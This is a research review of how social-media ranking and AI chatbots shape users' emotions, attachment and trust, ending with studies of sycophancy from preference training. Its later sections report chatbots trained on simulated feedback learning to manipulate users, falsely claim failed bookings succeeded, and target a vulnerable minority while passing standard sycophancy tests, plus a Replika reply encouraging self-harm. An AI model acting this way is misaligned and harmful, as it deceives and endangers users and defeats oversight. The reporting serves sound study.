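Marta could also start writing angrily without feeling any angrier, if her feed persuaded her that people there talk that way. She would probably overestimate their anger, as people tend to when they read others' tweets. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023) found that this error was larger among people who spent more time on social media to learn about politics. In follow-up experiments, overestimating individuals' outrage led people to overestimate the whole group's outrage and to see the group as more extreme and more accepting of hostility.

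Ranking would add a second error to this one. Suppose 50 people Marta follows post about the railway and ranking shows her the ten angriest posts. She sees an unrepresentative sample and reads each post as angrier than its author was, and both errors distort her idea of the normal tone. This is an inference from two separate findings. Brady and colleagues did not vary the ranking, and Milli and colleagues did not ask participants what they thought was normal on Twitter. In the mock-Twitter experiments described earlier, people who had scrolled through an outraged feed were much more likely to share an outraged tweet, which supports the next step, that Marta's idea of the normal tone would affect what she shares.

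### What people then write

The first large experiment on users' own words, and the most notorious, took place in January 2012, when Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people for one week without telling them. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported the results in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks* (2014). For some users, the software left out some of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and for others it left out some that contained negative words. A program then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

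People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand, and slightly more negative words. The pattern reversed for people who saw fewer negative posts. The largest of these effects was about 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers called this emotional contagion, but word counts cannot show that anyone's mood changed. A user whose friends all seem gloomy might think it tactless to post about a good holiday.

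The effects were tiny, but the paper caused an outcry because no one had asked users whether they wanted to take part. The researchers argued that people had consented by accepting Facebook's data-use policy when they signed up. Cornell University, where two of them had worked, had not put the study through full ethical review, on the grounds that Facebook had collected the data on its own. The journal later published an expression of concern that Facebook's practices might not have met the usual standards for informed consent and the right to opt out. Michelle Meyer and other bioethicists defended the study in part. They pointed out that Facebook constantly adjusts its feed, and argued that punishing the company for publishing a result would encourage it to keep the next one secret.

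Later researchers have mostly worked with volunteers who agree to install a browser extension. This solves the consent problem but makes the studies much smaller. A simple comparison would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.02 SD. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how many posts and replies people wrote, but their sample was too small to detect an effect as small as Facebook's, and counting posts doesn't measure their tone.

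Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues measured tone in a study of 742 people, recruited mostly through Twitter advertisements. They tracked participants' activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for two weeks, then used a browser extension to hide toxic posts and comments from half of them for six weeks. A classifier estimated the share of people who would find each text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and the extension hid any text that scored above 0.3. This removed about 7% of what those participants would have seen and cut the average toxicity of what they saw by 73%.

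Their own posts and comments became less toxic too, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. Most of what people write is harmless to begin with, so these percentages represent small absolute changes. On Twitter, the average toxicity score fell by 0.019, compared with an overall average of 0.075. On both platforms the change was 0.13 standard deviations, still several times the effect in the Facebook study. The effect was stronger in people whose feeds had been more toxic before the experiment. On YouTube the estimated drop was even larger, but so few participants commented there that it could have been chance.

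This is better evidence than the word counts that a feed can change how people write, but it doesn't show what, if anything, they learned. People can't return insults they never see. If the people who provoke Marta vanished from her feed, her replies would become politer at once, then ruder again when those people came back. To look for a shift in norms, the researchers asked participants at the end to rate how toxic seven statements were. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly, but only about half of the participants answered. Toxicity is also not the same as anger, since a post can be both furious and polite. And the extension removed posts, whereas ranking mostly moves them up or down.

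Experiments with individual feeds also leave out the reward for angry posts, which may be the strongest influence on what people write. When an extension calms Marta's feed, she and everyone she reads are still posting under the old ranking, so her angry posts still reach more people and get more likes than her calm ones. Changing the ranking for a whole platform would change that reward for every writer at once. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects in that case, because journalists, politicians and other prolific posters would adapt to the new ranking. Their extension collected 1.2 million posts and comments that participants wrote during the six months, but they emphasise effects on polarisation, user experience and time spent.

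### Switching the ranking on and off

The anger in Piccardi's experiment seemed to pass quickly, but a larger experiment on X gives a reason to doubt that a platform could undo the effects of ranking by switching it off. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 that randomly assigned users to the algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of accounts they followed. The experiment lasted about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed it. About three-quarters of them had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some participants and off for others.

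Switching the algorithmic feed on shifted users' political opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on a combined index. For example, users became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching it off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues trace part of the difference to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed users posts by conservative activists, and some users followed those activists and kept following them after returning to the chronological feed, which draws on the accounts a user follows.

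The study measured political attitudes and which accounts people followed, but not the emotional tone of what they wrote. It found no effect in either direction on hostility between parties or on well-being. The two groups also differed from the start. Users who had chosen the chronological feed may have been more open to influence or less familiar with the algorithm's content, so the accounts people followed may not fully explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect.

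If people pick up angry accounts in the same way, some of the anger would stay in their feeds after they turned ranking off. Marta might follow three railway campaigners whom the algorithm showed her, switch to the chronological feed, and still see their posts every morning. The Twitter audit would also understate the total effect of ranking because, as Milli and colleagues point out, the recent tweets they used for comparison came from accounts that people had partly discovered through the algorithm.

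## Warm chatbots, emotional disclosure and attachment

Marta's reward for posting about a cancelled train comes from other people, but when she tells a chatbot about the quarrel with her sister, the software itself responds, within seconds and every time. In a survey for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a third of 2,028 British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 8% did so weekly. Most of these users turned to a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and few used a companion app such as Replika. Such conversations might change how readily people show emotion, whom they show it to, and whether they become attached, meaning that losing the chatbot would upset them.

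### Why people open up to a chatbot

A chatbot is available at any hour, costs little or nothing, and doesn't get tired of hearing about the same problem. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, point out that users need not worry about annoying it. People also expect it not to judge them. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked 1,894 people to recall a recent emotional experience and imagine sharing it with a chatbot or with another participant. Participants expected the person to be more supportive than the chatbot, but also much more judgemental and somewhat less likely to keep the experience confidential. The researchers then paired some participants with a stranger for five minutes, and these participants found the stranger far less judgemental than they had expected.

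A chatbot's replies can also encourage users to confide more. Chatbots tend to mirror the emotional tone of a message, as Fang, Liu and colleagues note in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). If Marta writes that she is hurt, the chatbot agrees that it must hurt, which gives her a reason to go on. Some chatbots also share things about themselves, including experiences they cannot have had. People usually confide more deeply when the other person confides in return, and the same can happen with chatbots. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which users disclosed more deeply to a chatbot that talked about itself.

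Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested whether personalising a chatbot affects how close people feel to it and how much they disclose. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a questionnaire, and a third's had no information about the user. All three groups felt closer to the chatbot each day and described their conversations as increasingly intimate, and neither kind of personalisation affected this. The number of personal details in people's messages did rise faster with memory, by about 0.25 per session compared with 0.16 without it. The difference in the average number, 3.34 against 3.04, narrowly missed statistical significance.

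So repetition accounted for most of the growing closeness. Users' existing views of chatbots seem to matter too. Hwang's team asked 110 users of Replika and Character.AI, a similar app, to talk once a week to a chatbot with no designed personality. Their ratings of their own companion predicted their ratings of the new chatbot, and the two sets began to converge from the third week. However, only 84 people were still taking part in the fourth week, and they may have been the most enthusiastic.

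Comforting users when they confide in a chatbot may reinforce disclosure. None of these studies shows such conditioning, because none made the comfort depend on whether users disclosed something. Disclosure could also grow through familiarity or a change in norms. Akbulut's participants, for instance, came to think it more acceptable for people to share intimate information with AI.

### Setting the dose of warmth

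To isolate the effects of warmth, researchers have to vary it while keeping the rest of the chatbot the same. Kirk and colleagues varied it with a steering vector, which alters the model's internal workings. Researchers can also instruct a model to be friendly or formal, but users can undo this by asking for a different manner.

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which the researchers add to the activations at one layer:

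h′ = h + λ·v

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector, and λ is the dose. The researchers trained v on 15,896 examples that contrasted a reply seeking a relationship with a reply avoiding one. They left the model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, unchanged and adjusted v until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and relationship-avoiding replies less likely, and subtracting it did the opposite. Steering worked best at layer 31.

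At λ = 1, the model expresses feelings, claims experiences and shows interest in the user. At λ = −1 it is formal and impersonal, and at 0 it behaves as usual. In a preliminary study with 297 people, ratings of the model's sociability rose roughly linearly with λ, and its replies remained coherent. When simulated users asked strongly steered models to change their manner, the models' scores moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models that had only verbal instructions. Higher settings also made the model more sycophantic (more inclined to agree with or flatter the user), so the trial cannot fully separate the effects of warmth from those of sycophancy.

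In the main trial, researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five doses between −1 and 1. They also assigned each participant to discuss either emotional matters or British policy, with a chatbot that either had memory or did not. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who began, 1,820 finished. A separate group of 1,506 had one session and returned a month later. The researchers assigned doses at random within each group but did not randomly assign people to the groups, so comparisons of one session with twenty are weaker evidence.

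At first, people found the warm models (λ above zero) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session and those of the cold models rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people getting used to a cold chatbot. People never found the warm models more helpful. They found a moderate dose of warmth, λ = 0.5, most engaging and liked the warmest setting less. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 had a dose of about 0.28, not far below the peak.

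Each week, participants rated how sad they were that their conversations had finished, which the researchers called separation distress. It was 6 points higher with warm models. It rose by an average of about 2 points a week across all levels of warmth, and slightly faster at higher levels. But most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access for good, so it may have been a reaction to the ending more than an attachment that had been growing all month. Over the same weeks, participants came to feel less understood by the chatbot, although those using warm models still felt more understood than the others.

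Warm models made people about 2.5 points more comfortable sharing personal thoughts, but the topic of conversation had a larger effect. People who talked about emotional matters were 4 points more comfortable than those who talked about policy in the first week, and 9 points more comfortable by the fourth. This is good evidence that talking to a chatbot about feelings makes people more comfortable doing so again, at least with that chatbot. The trial did not measure whether they also opened up more to friends.

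The warm models did not make people measurably healthier or less lonely than the cold ones did. The researchers combined standard questionnaires into two scores, one for emotional health (depression, anxiety and well-being) and one for social health. The difference between warm and cold models was 0.00 SD for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). Intervals this narrow make a sizeable average benefit or harm unlikely, but they don't rule out serious harm to a few people. These results also compare one chatbot with another, not with using no chatbot.

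After a month, people who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who discussed policy. Compared with the single-session group, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had not declined. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations did no direct harm but took up time people could have used better. That explanation depends on the non-random comparison with the single-session group, and it is unclear why discussing policy with a chatbot would improve someone's mood.

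### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it or continue it. Usually the two go together. In addiction they can come apart, so that a gambler keeps playing long after the enjoyment has gone. Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild version of this. They used ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was to measure liking, and separation distress to measure wanting, then sorted participants by how each changed over the month:

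| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Wanting did not rise | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The 23% of people in the top right corner wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. Warm models led to one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people who used one instead of a cold model, which implies rates of about 25% with warm models and 21% with cold ones. Among people who had both a warm model and emotional conversations, there was one additional case for every 11 people.

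Epidemiologists call this statistic the "number needed to harm", but the harm here is a pattern of answers, not a disorder. Wanting was also measured with a single question, and participants may have given higher answers because the study was about to end. Two other results are consistent with those answers, however. After a month with a warm model, people were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, whereas a single session had no such effect a month later. When the study ended, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the chatbot, at about twice the odds found after a single session. The researchers did not contact the four-week group again after access to the chatbot ended, so the trial doesn't show how long the wanting lasted.

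### Heavy use and loneliness

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a 28-day trial that asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and 981 people completed it. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Fang and colleagues report the main results, and *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combines them with data from ordinary users.

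In the first version of their paper, Fang and colleagues reported that voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users, after adjustment for time spent. The revised version reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions. The adjustment was risky because the voices affected how long people talked. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day, and users of the engaging voice averaged 6.2. If a lively voice keeps people talking and long conversations do harm, adjusting for time makes the voice look better than it is.

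The trial's other main finding was that people who chose to talk to the chatbot for longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjustment for their initial levels on these measures. Average daily use ranged from one minute to nearly 28 minutes. The changes in sociability and dependence were clearest among the heaviest users.

This doesn't show that long conversations caused the decline, because nobody was assigned to talk for longer. Suppose Marta and her sister stop speaking in the second week. Marta would feel lonelier and would probably spend more time with the chatbot, even if the chatbot had no effect on her loneliness. Adjusting for how lonely she was at the start would not account for this, since the sisters stopped speaking later. Phang and colleagues found that people who were lonelier before the trial showed more emotion in their conversations,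 which suggests that at least some use comes from emotional need.

The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the month, but holidays or the season could explain both changes. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, but fewer than two in five are in the results, and people who found the chatbot boring or upsetting may have dropped out.

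OpenAI's data on ordinary users suggest that averages can hide a small group who often have emotional conversations with chatbots. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most seldom or never had conversations that automated classifiers flagged for emotional cues such as affection or seeking support. Such conversations were common among the most emotional tenth of users, and made up more than half of all conversations for a few people. Most heavy users changed little over three months. A small number became more emotional and others less so, but the data cannot show whether the chatbot or events in their lives caused the change.

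A longer study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), followed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia through a year of their normal chatbot use. Of the 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated at the next survey.

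In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn considers the second result the more surprising and important one. It is also less certain, because it appeared only on a single question about isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict feeling more disconnected. Knowing which change came first makes a causal link more plausible but doesn't prove it, since a slow decline in someone's social life could produce both changes. Folk and Dunn urge caution because the analysis was exploratory.

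Studies have also found benefits, mostly over shorter periods. The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes research by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness as much as talking to a person did. Kirk's participants felt slightly better immediately after a conversation with a warm model than with a cold one, though the benefit shrank over the month. These findings are compatible with the null results on health, because a conversation can cheer someone up for an evening without making them less lonely by the end of the month.

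Some users also value chatbots when they have little other support. Scientific American describes an analysis of posts about Replika in which people praised it for supporting them through mental-health problems and listening without judgement. The same analysis found that Replika had told a user who asked about self-harm to go ahead. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users* (2026) reports that people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being, although people with few friends may have the most to gain from a patient listener. Here too, distress could have led people to confide in the chatbots.

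Why people talk to a chatbot may matter more than how often they do. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, contacted 114 people a year after a five-week experiment. During the experiment, those who used AI daily for social and emotional purposes had become more attached to it but not measurably more dependent. A year later, using AI to manage feelings was more closely related than frequency of use to problematic use, meaning use that people find hard to control and that disrupts their lives. Some of that link probably comes from overlap between the measures, because the scale for problematic use includes turning to AI to relieve anxiety or helplessness.

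### Choosing a chatbot again

If talking with a chatbot makes people more likely to choose one next time, even small effects could gradually change whom they confide in. Shi and colleagues tested the first step in two experiments, one with GPT-4o and one with Claude Opus 4.6. Asked whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a chatbot or a human stranger, about two-thirds of participants chose the chatbot. The researchers then assigned partners largely at random and told participants which kind they had. After a five-minute text conversation, participants rated it.

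People who chose the chatbot, and were given it, rated the conversation higher for empathy and enjoyment than any other group. Those who wanted a person but were given the chatbot rated it no more empathic than others rated a human partner. The chatbot's replies to the two groups did not differ in empathy when scored by a language model, so people's expectations seem to have affected their ratings. This limits earlier findings that AI gives better emotional support than people, since many of those studies hid the source of the replies or gave participants no choice.

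Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose AI over a stranger in future, up only slightly from about 68% before the conversation. Among those who had talked to a person, the share fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Talking to the chatbot made people more likely to choose AI than talking to a stranger did, which Shi and colleagues take as evidence that using AI for support leads people to choose it again. But most of the gap came from people who moved towards human listeners after talking to one, perhaps because the stranger had judged them less than they feared.

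Their fourth study covers a longer period and people in general, not only strangers. Over a month, the share of participants who would choose AI for personal matters rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (They could choose both.) Willingness to choose AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among participants assigned personal conversations and fell by 1.2 points among those assigned impersonal ones.

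This study is a new analysis of the same 981 people in the MIT and OpenAI trial, so it is not independent evidence, and it has the same heavy dropout. Before the first conversation, 31.6% of the personal group would have chosen AI, compared with 20.2% of the impersonal group. The analysis adjusted for this gap, which is wider than random assignment would usually leave. Participants reported only what they would do, and nobody recorded whom they actually turned to.

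Akbulut's trial found a possible similar shift after only five days. People whose chatbot either knew nothing about them or remembered earlier conversations became less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice, while people whose chatbot had a questionnaire profile of them did not. The researchers suggest that a chatbot with a profile seems more like a machine and so competes less with people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it is hard to know how much of the decline the conversations caused.

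### When a companion changes

Users' reactions when a company abruptly alters or withdraws a chatbot show how attached some of them are. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, found that active Replika users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology. In February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors, Replika suddenly stopped engaging in erotic role play. Some adult users experienced the change as a romantic rejection.

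*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a later study by De Freitas and colleagues. The study compared Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after that update with posts from around the time OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less effusive GPT-5 in August 2025. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on forums about Replika and from 20% to 33% on forums about ChatGPT. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20% of the posts expressing this kind of loss on the Replika forums, and about 15% on the ChatGPT forums, also mentioned mental health.

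The updates affected everyone at once, so a general change in users' lives is unlikely to explain the jump. But an unpopular update also brings people to a forum to complain, so the mix of people posting may have changed. Forum members are also keener than most users, and their word choice is not enough to diagnose them. OpenAI responded to the #Keep4o protest campaign by restoring GPT-4o for a time, then set a final shutdown for February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*.

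De Freitas thinks attachment to AI can give people a sense of security and make them more resilient, so he does not regard it as a problem in itself. The risk he sees is that a company's decisions can then hurt them. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) predicts that more of these relationships will end as regulators require protections for vulnerable users, and finds that no platform has deliberately designed a way to end them.

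### What makes people hold back

People who confide in software may still fear that someone else will read the conversation. Kwesi and colleagues described nine privacy and security controls to 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least monthly. They asked how each control would affect participants' willingness to talk about anxiety, depression or relationship trouble. Participants said that being able to delete a conversation or a whole account would increase their willingness most, and that anonymous chats would increase it about as much. Some people, including one who used the phrase "cringe archive", wanted to avoid rereading their own worst moments.

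Local processing, which keeps computation on the user's own device, ranked last. It should in principle give strong protection, but many participants did not understand it. An option to keep conversations out of the model's training data also ranked low, partly because it reminded people that the company might otherwise train on their conversations. These rankings compare the controls with the ability to delete, so they don't show that a training opt-out makes people less open than no control at all. The situations were also imaginary, and someone in distress may not stop to look for a privacy setting.

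An additional login step made participants less willing to start a conversation, though they thought it protected them as well as deletion did. One pointed out that logging in takes more energy when you are depressed. Many worried more about a partner or relative picking up their phone than about hackers. About one in six doubted that any control would protect them, because they could not check whether a company had deleted its copy.

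Safety measures could have a similar effect if people expect honesty to have consequences. One participant feared that being too frank about mental health could bring the police to the door. Someone who believes this might play down a crisis or not mention it, making the danger harder for the chatbot to recognise. In the MIT and OpenAI data, participants whose chatbot more often suggested sources of support were more likely to choose AI again for personal matters, which gives no sign that ordinary offers of help drive people away. But chatbots make such suggestions mainly to people who are already confiding in them, so this correlation is weak evidence about those who held back.

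## Chatbots trained on approval, and how flattery affects conduct

Suppose Marta tells a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister, and it consoles her rather than asking how her sister saw it. She taps the thumbs-up. Developers can train the chatbot on ratings like hers, and on the choices of people they pay to compare replies. This training makes similar replies more likely for every user. If those replies make people enjoy being told they are right even more, the next round of ratings will favour agreement more strongly, and the next model will agree more.

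This loop is a common explanation for sycophancy (agreement or flattery put ahead of accuracy or good advice). Experiments so far have tested its parts separately, and the evidence is much stronger for some parts than for others.

### From ratings to replies

Developers train a chatbot in stages. The model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, and then learns from example answers to users' requests. In a third stage, preference training, people compare pairs of replies to the same message. (The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.) A separate reward model learns to give each reply a score, r, that predicts their choices:

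P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training then favours high-scoring replies while keeping the chatbot fairly close to its starting point. In the textbook version, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a chatbot agrees with Marta half the time and corrects her half the time, and raters prefer the agreeing reply in 55 of 100 comparisons. The agreeing reply then scores higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.20. With β at 5, the odds of agreement rise from 1 to e^(5 × 0.20), or about 2.7. Training has amplified the raters' slight preference, and the chatbot now agrees with Marta 73% of the time.

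In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Shapira and colleagues work out that training on approval makes a model agree with users more if, among the replies it already gives, those that agree with the user score higher on average than those that correct the user. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias, which checking whether they agree with one another will not reveal.

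### Serving a preference or changing it

That calculation holds the raters' tastes fixed. The idea that software might do better by changing users' tastes predates today's chatbots. *Unknowable Manipulators* (Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter, 2017) describes the software behind a social feed as a learner whose model of the world includes an estimate of the user's mental state. It compares the software to a bar owner who hands out salty snacks to sell more drinks.

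Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a formal version. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard description of a system that acts step by step. At each step t the system is in a state sₜ, takes an action aₜ, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Carroll and colleagues add the person's own condition, θₜ, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's action can affect θ, and θ determines how the person rates what happens. A system that maximises ratings as they arrive is maximising

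U = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Each reply is scored by what the person thinks of it at that moment, regardless of how they formed that opinion. The system can therefore raise its total score either by satisfying the person's preferences or by changing them into ones that are easier to satisfy.

In an invented example, Marta rates two chatbot replies out of 10, one flattering and one candid. She prefers candour at first and still does after a candid reply, but a flattering reply makes her prefer flattery next time.

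| Marta's preference when she rates | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Candour | 6 | 4 |
| Flattery | 2 | 10 |

Two candid replies earn 6 + 6 = 12 points. Two flattering replies earn 4 + 10 = 14, because the first earns two points less than a candid reply would but leads her to rate the second higher. Candour followed by flattery earns 10, and the reverse earns 6. So the system earns the most by changing how she rates replies, although a system that maximised only the next rating would have been candid.

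Whether that outcome is bad for Marta depends on whether it is judged by her original or her later preferences. Two flattering replies are worth 8 and two candid ones 12 by her original preferences, but 20 and 4 by her later ones. Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous because no course of action is best by both standards, and they argue that mathematics cannot determine which standard should count.

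How far ahead the system looks also matters. If the converted Marta rated flattery at 7 instead of 10, the system would gain from changing her only if it planned over at least four replies. Carroll and colleagues show that short-sighted systems are still unsafe. Clickbait gains a click now but loses the reader's trust later, so a short-sighted system will choose it even when a far-sighted one might not. The timing of the rating can also create an incentive to flatter. If Marta rates the reply after the flattery has worked on her, flattery scores 10 against 6 and wins with a single reply. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary preference training resembles this case, since people judge a reply after reading it.

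They compared eight possible goals for such a system and found a flaw in each. Some rewarded unwanted influence, and others were so cautious that the system would often do nothing. For instance, a system that judges everything by the user's initial preferences can keep flattering someone who wanted flattery at first but would otherwise have grown out of it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) more modestly suggests estimating before release how a system would shift users' preferences, and penalising shifts outside a range the designers consider safe. The penalty worked in simulation, but designers still have to choose the range.

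### What systems have learned in simulations

A system may never learn that changing people would raise its score. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, therefore distinguish three conditions. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the score, revealed if the system would learn that behaviour given enough training, and pursued if the system actually behaves that way. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a system changes the data it will later receive, as when a news site alters its readers' interests and they become easier to predict.

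The researchers built a toy news site to see what would reveal this incentive. Simulated readers became more interested in whatever topic appeared at the top, and they visited more or less often depending on whether they liked it. The software's only task was to predict the next click. The researchers then trained 20 copies at once, regularly replacing the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate. Accuracy improved faster, and the readers' interests shifted further. The task was the same, but the selection favoured copies whose earlier choices had made their readers more predictable. A company that tests several versions of a chatbot and keeps the one with the best ratings does something similar, though much more slowly.

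The researchers built the shifting interests into the simulation, so it shows how software might exploit such a weakness, but not whether real readers have it. The mix of readers also changed as some types stopped coming, often until only one was left. Approval of a flattering chatbot could likewise rise if people who dislike flattery stop using it.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on ratings from users simulated by language models. Wherever harmful replies earned approval, the chatbots learned to give them within a few rounds, despite earlier safety training. They encouraged self-destructive plans, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded and endorsed extreme political views. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement of self-destructive plans, the chatbot learned to recognise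 those users and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy then showed nothing unusual. Filtering out harmful conversations before training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

The simulated users rewarded what the researchers had set them up to reward, so these results are not evidence about people. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of real users may give similar feedback, which is plausible, but they did not test it. They also used fairly small models and conversations of one or two turns. Their chatbots mostly exploited preferences the users already had. They came closest to changing users in a setting where undecided users asked about a risky step. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. The simulation then had them enjoy the result and rate the chatbot's later replies more highly.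 The researchers call this setting unrealistic.

### What approval has done to real models

Training a chatbot on real users' approval produces more approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a test on a chatbot in public use, where people could leave a "love" reaction on a message. The developers trained two new versions to earn these reactions and randomly assigned users to one of them or to the original. The moderately trained version got 9.7% more reactions than the original and the heavily trained one got 28% more, but the heavily trained one also began to end conversations needlessly. The test measured how users reacted to the new versions, not whether those versions changed the users.

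People reward agreement less consistently than the usual explanation suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices between replies. The two replies were often equally agreeable, but when they differed, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in two of the collections and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was harmless because the user was right. The collections differed most when the user was wrong on a moral or personal matter. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the reply they prefer, people then chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 23 percentage points. In a collection designed to capture diverse values from five countries, they chose the less agreeable reply more often, by 2 points. So whether raters reward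 flattery depends a good deal on who they are and what they think they are judging.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, question whether preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. They took three models whose developers had released a copy after every stage of training, and ran three tests of sycophancy on each copy. Before any preference training, the models already scored at least 92% of what they scored after it. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. Most of the sycophancy came from earlier training on ordinary text and example answers.

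Other researchers have found a larger role for the later stages. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 models in which this kind of training amplified sycophancy, and argues that findings conflict partly because of how sycophancy is tested. A model may abandon an answer under pressure because it is easily swayed or because it was never sure, and counting changed answers does not distinguish the two. The example answers may also come from older models already trained on people's approval, which Yang's comparison would not reveal. Still, Yang's results make it hard to blame Marta's thumbs-up for most of the flattery she receives. Developers choose the example answers and could choose less flattering ones.

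### How sycophantic chatbots are now

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In cases from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models sided with the user 51% of the time. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, according to the paper's preprint, but companies have since replaced most of the models.

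Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, on opinion questions in which the user first states a view. The model agreed with the user 71.7% of the time by default and 54.8% when instructed to put accuracy before agreement. A model that ignored the user's view would be expected to agree about half the time on a two-way question. In another test, simulated users kept insisting on a wrong answer. The model ended up with the right answer 59.6% of the time by default and 81.9% with the instruction.

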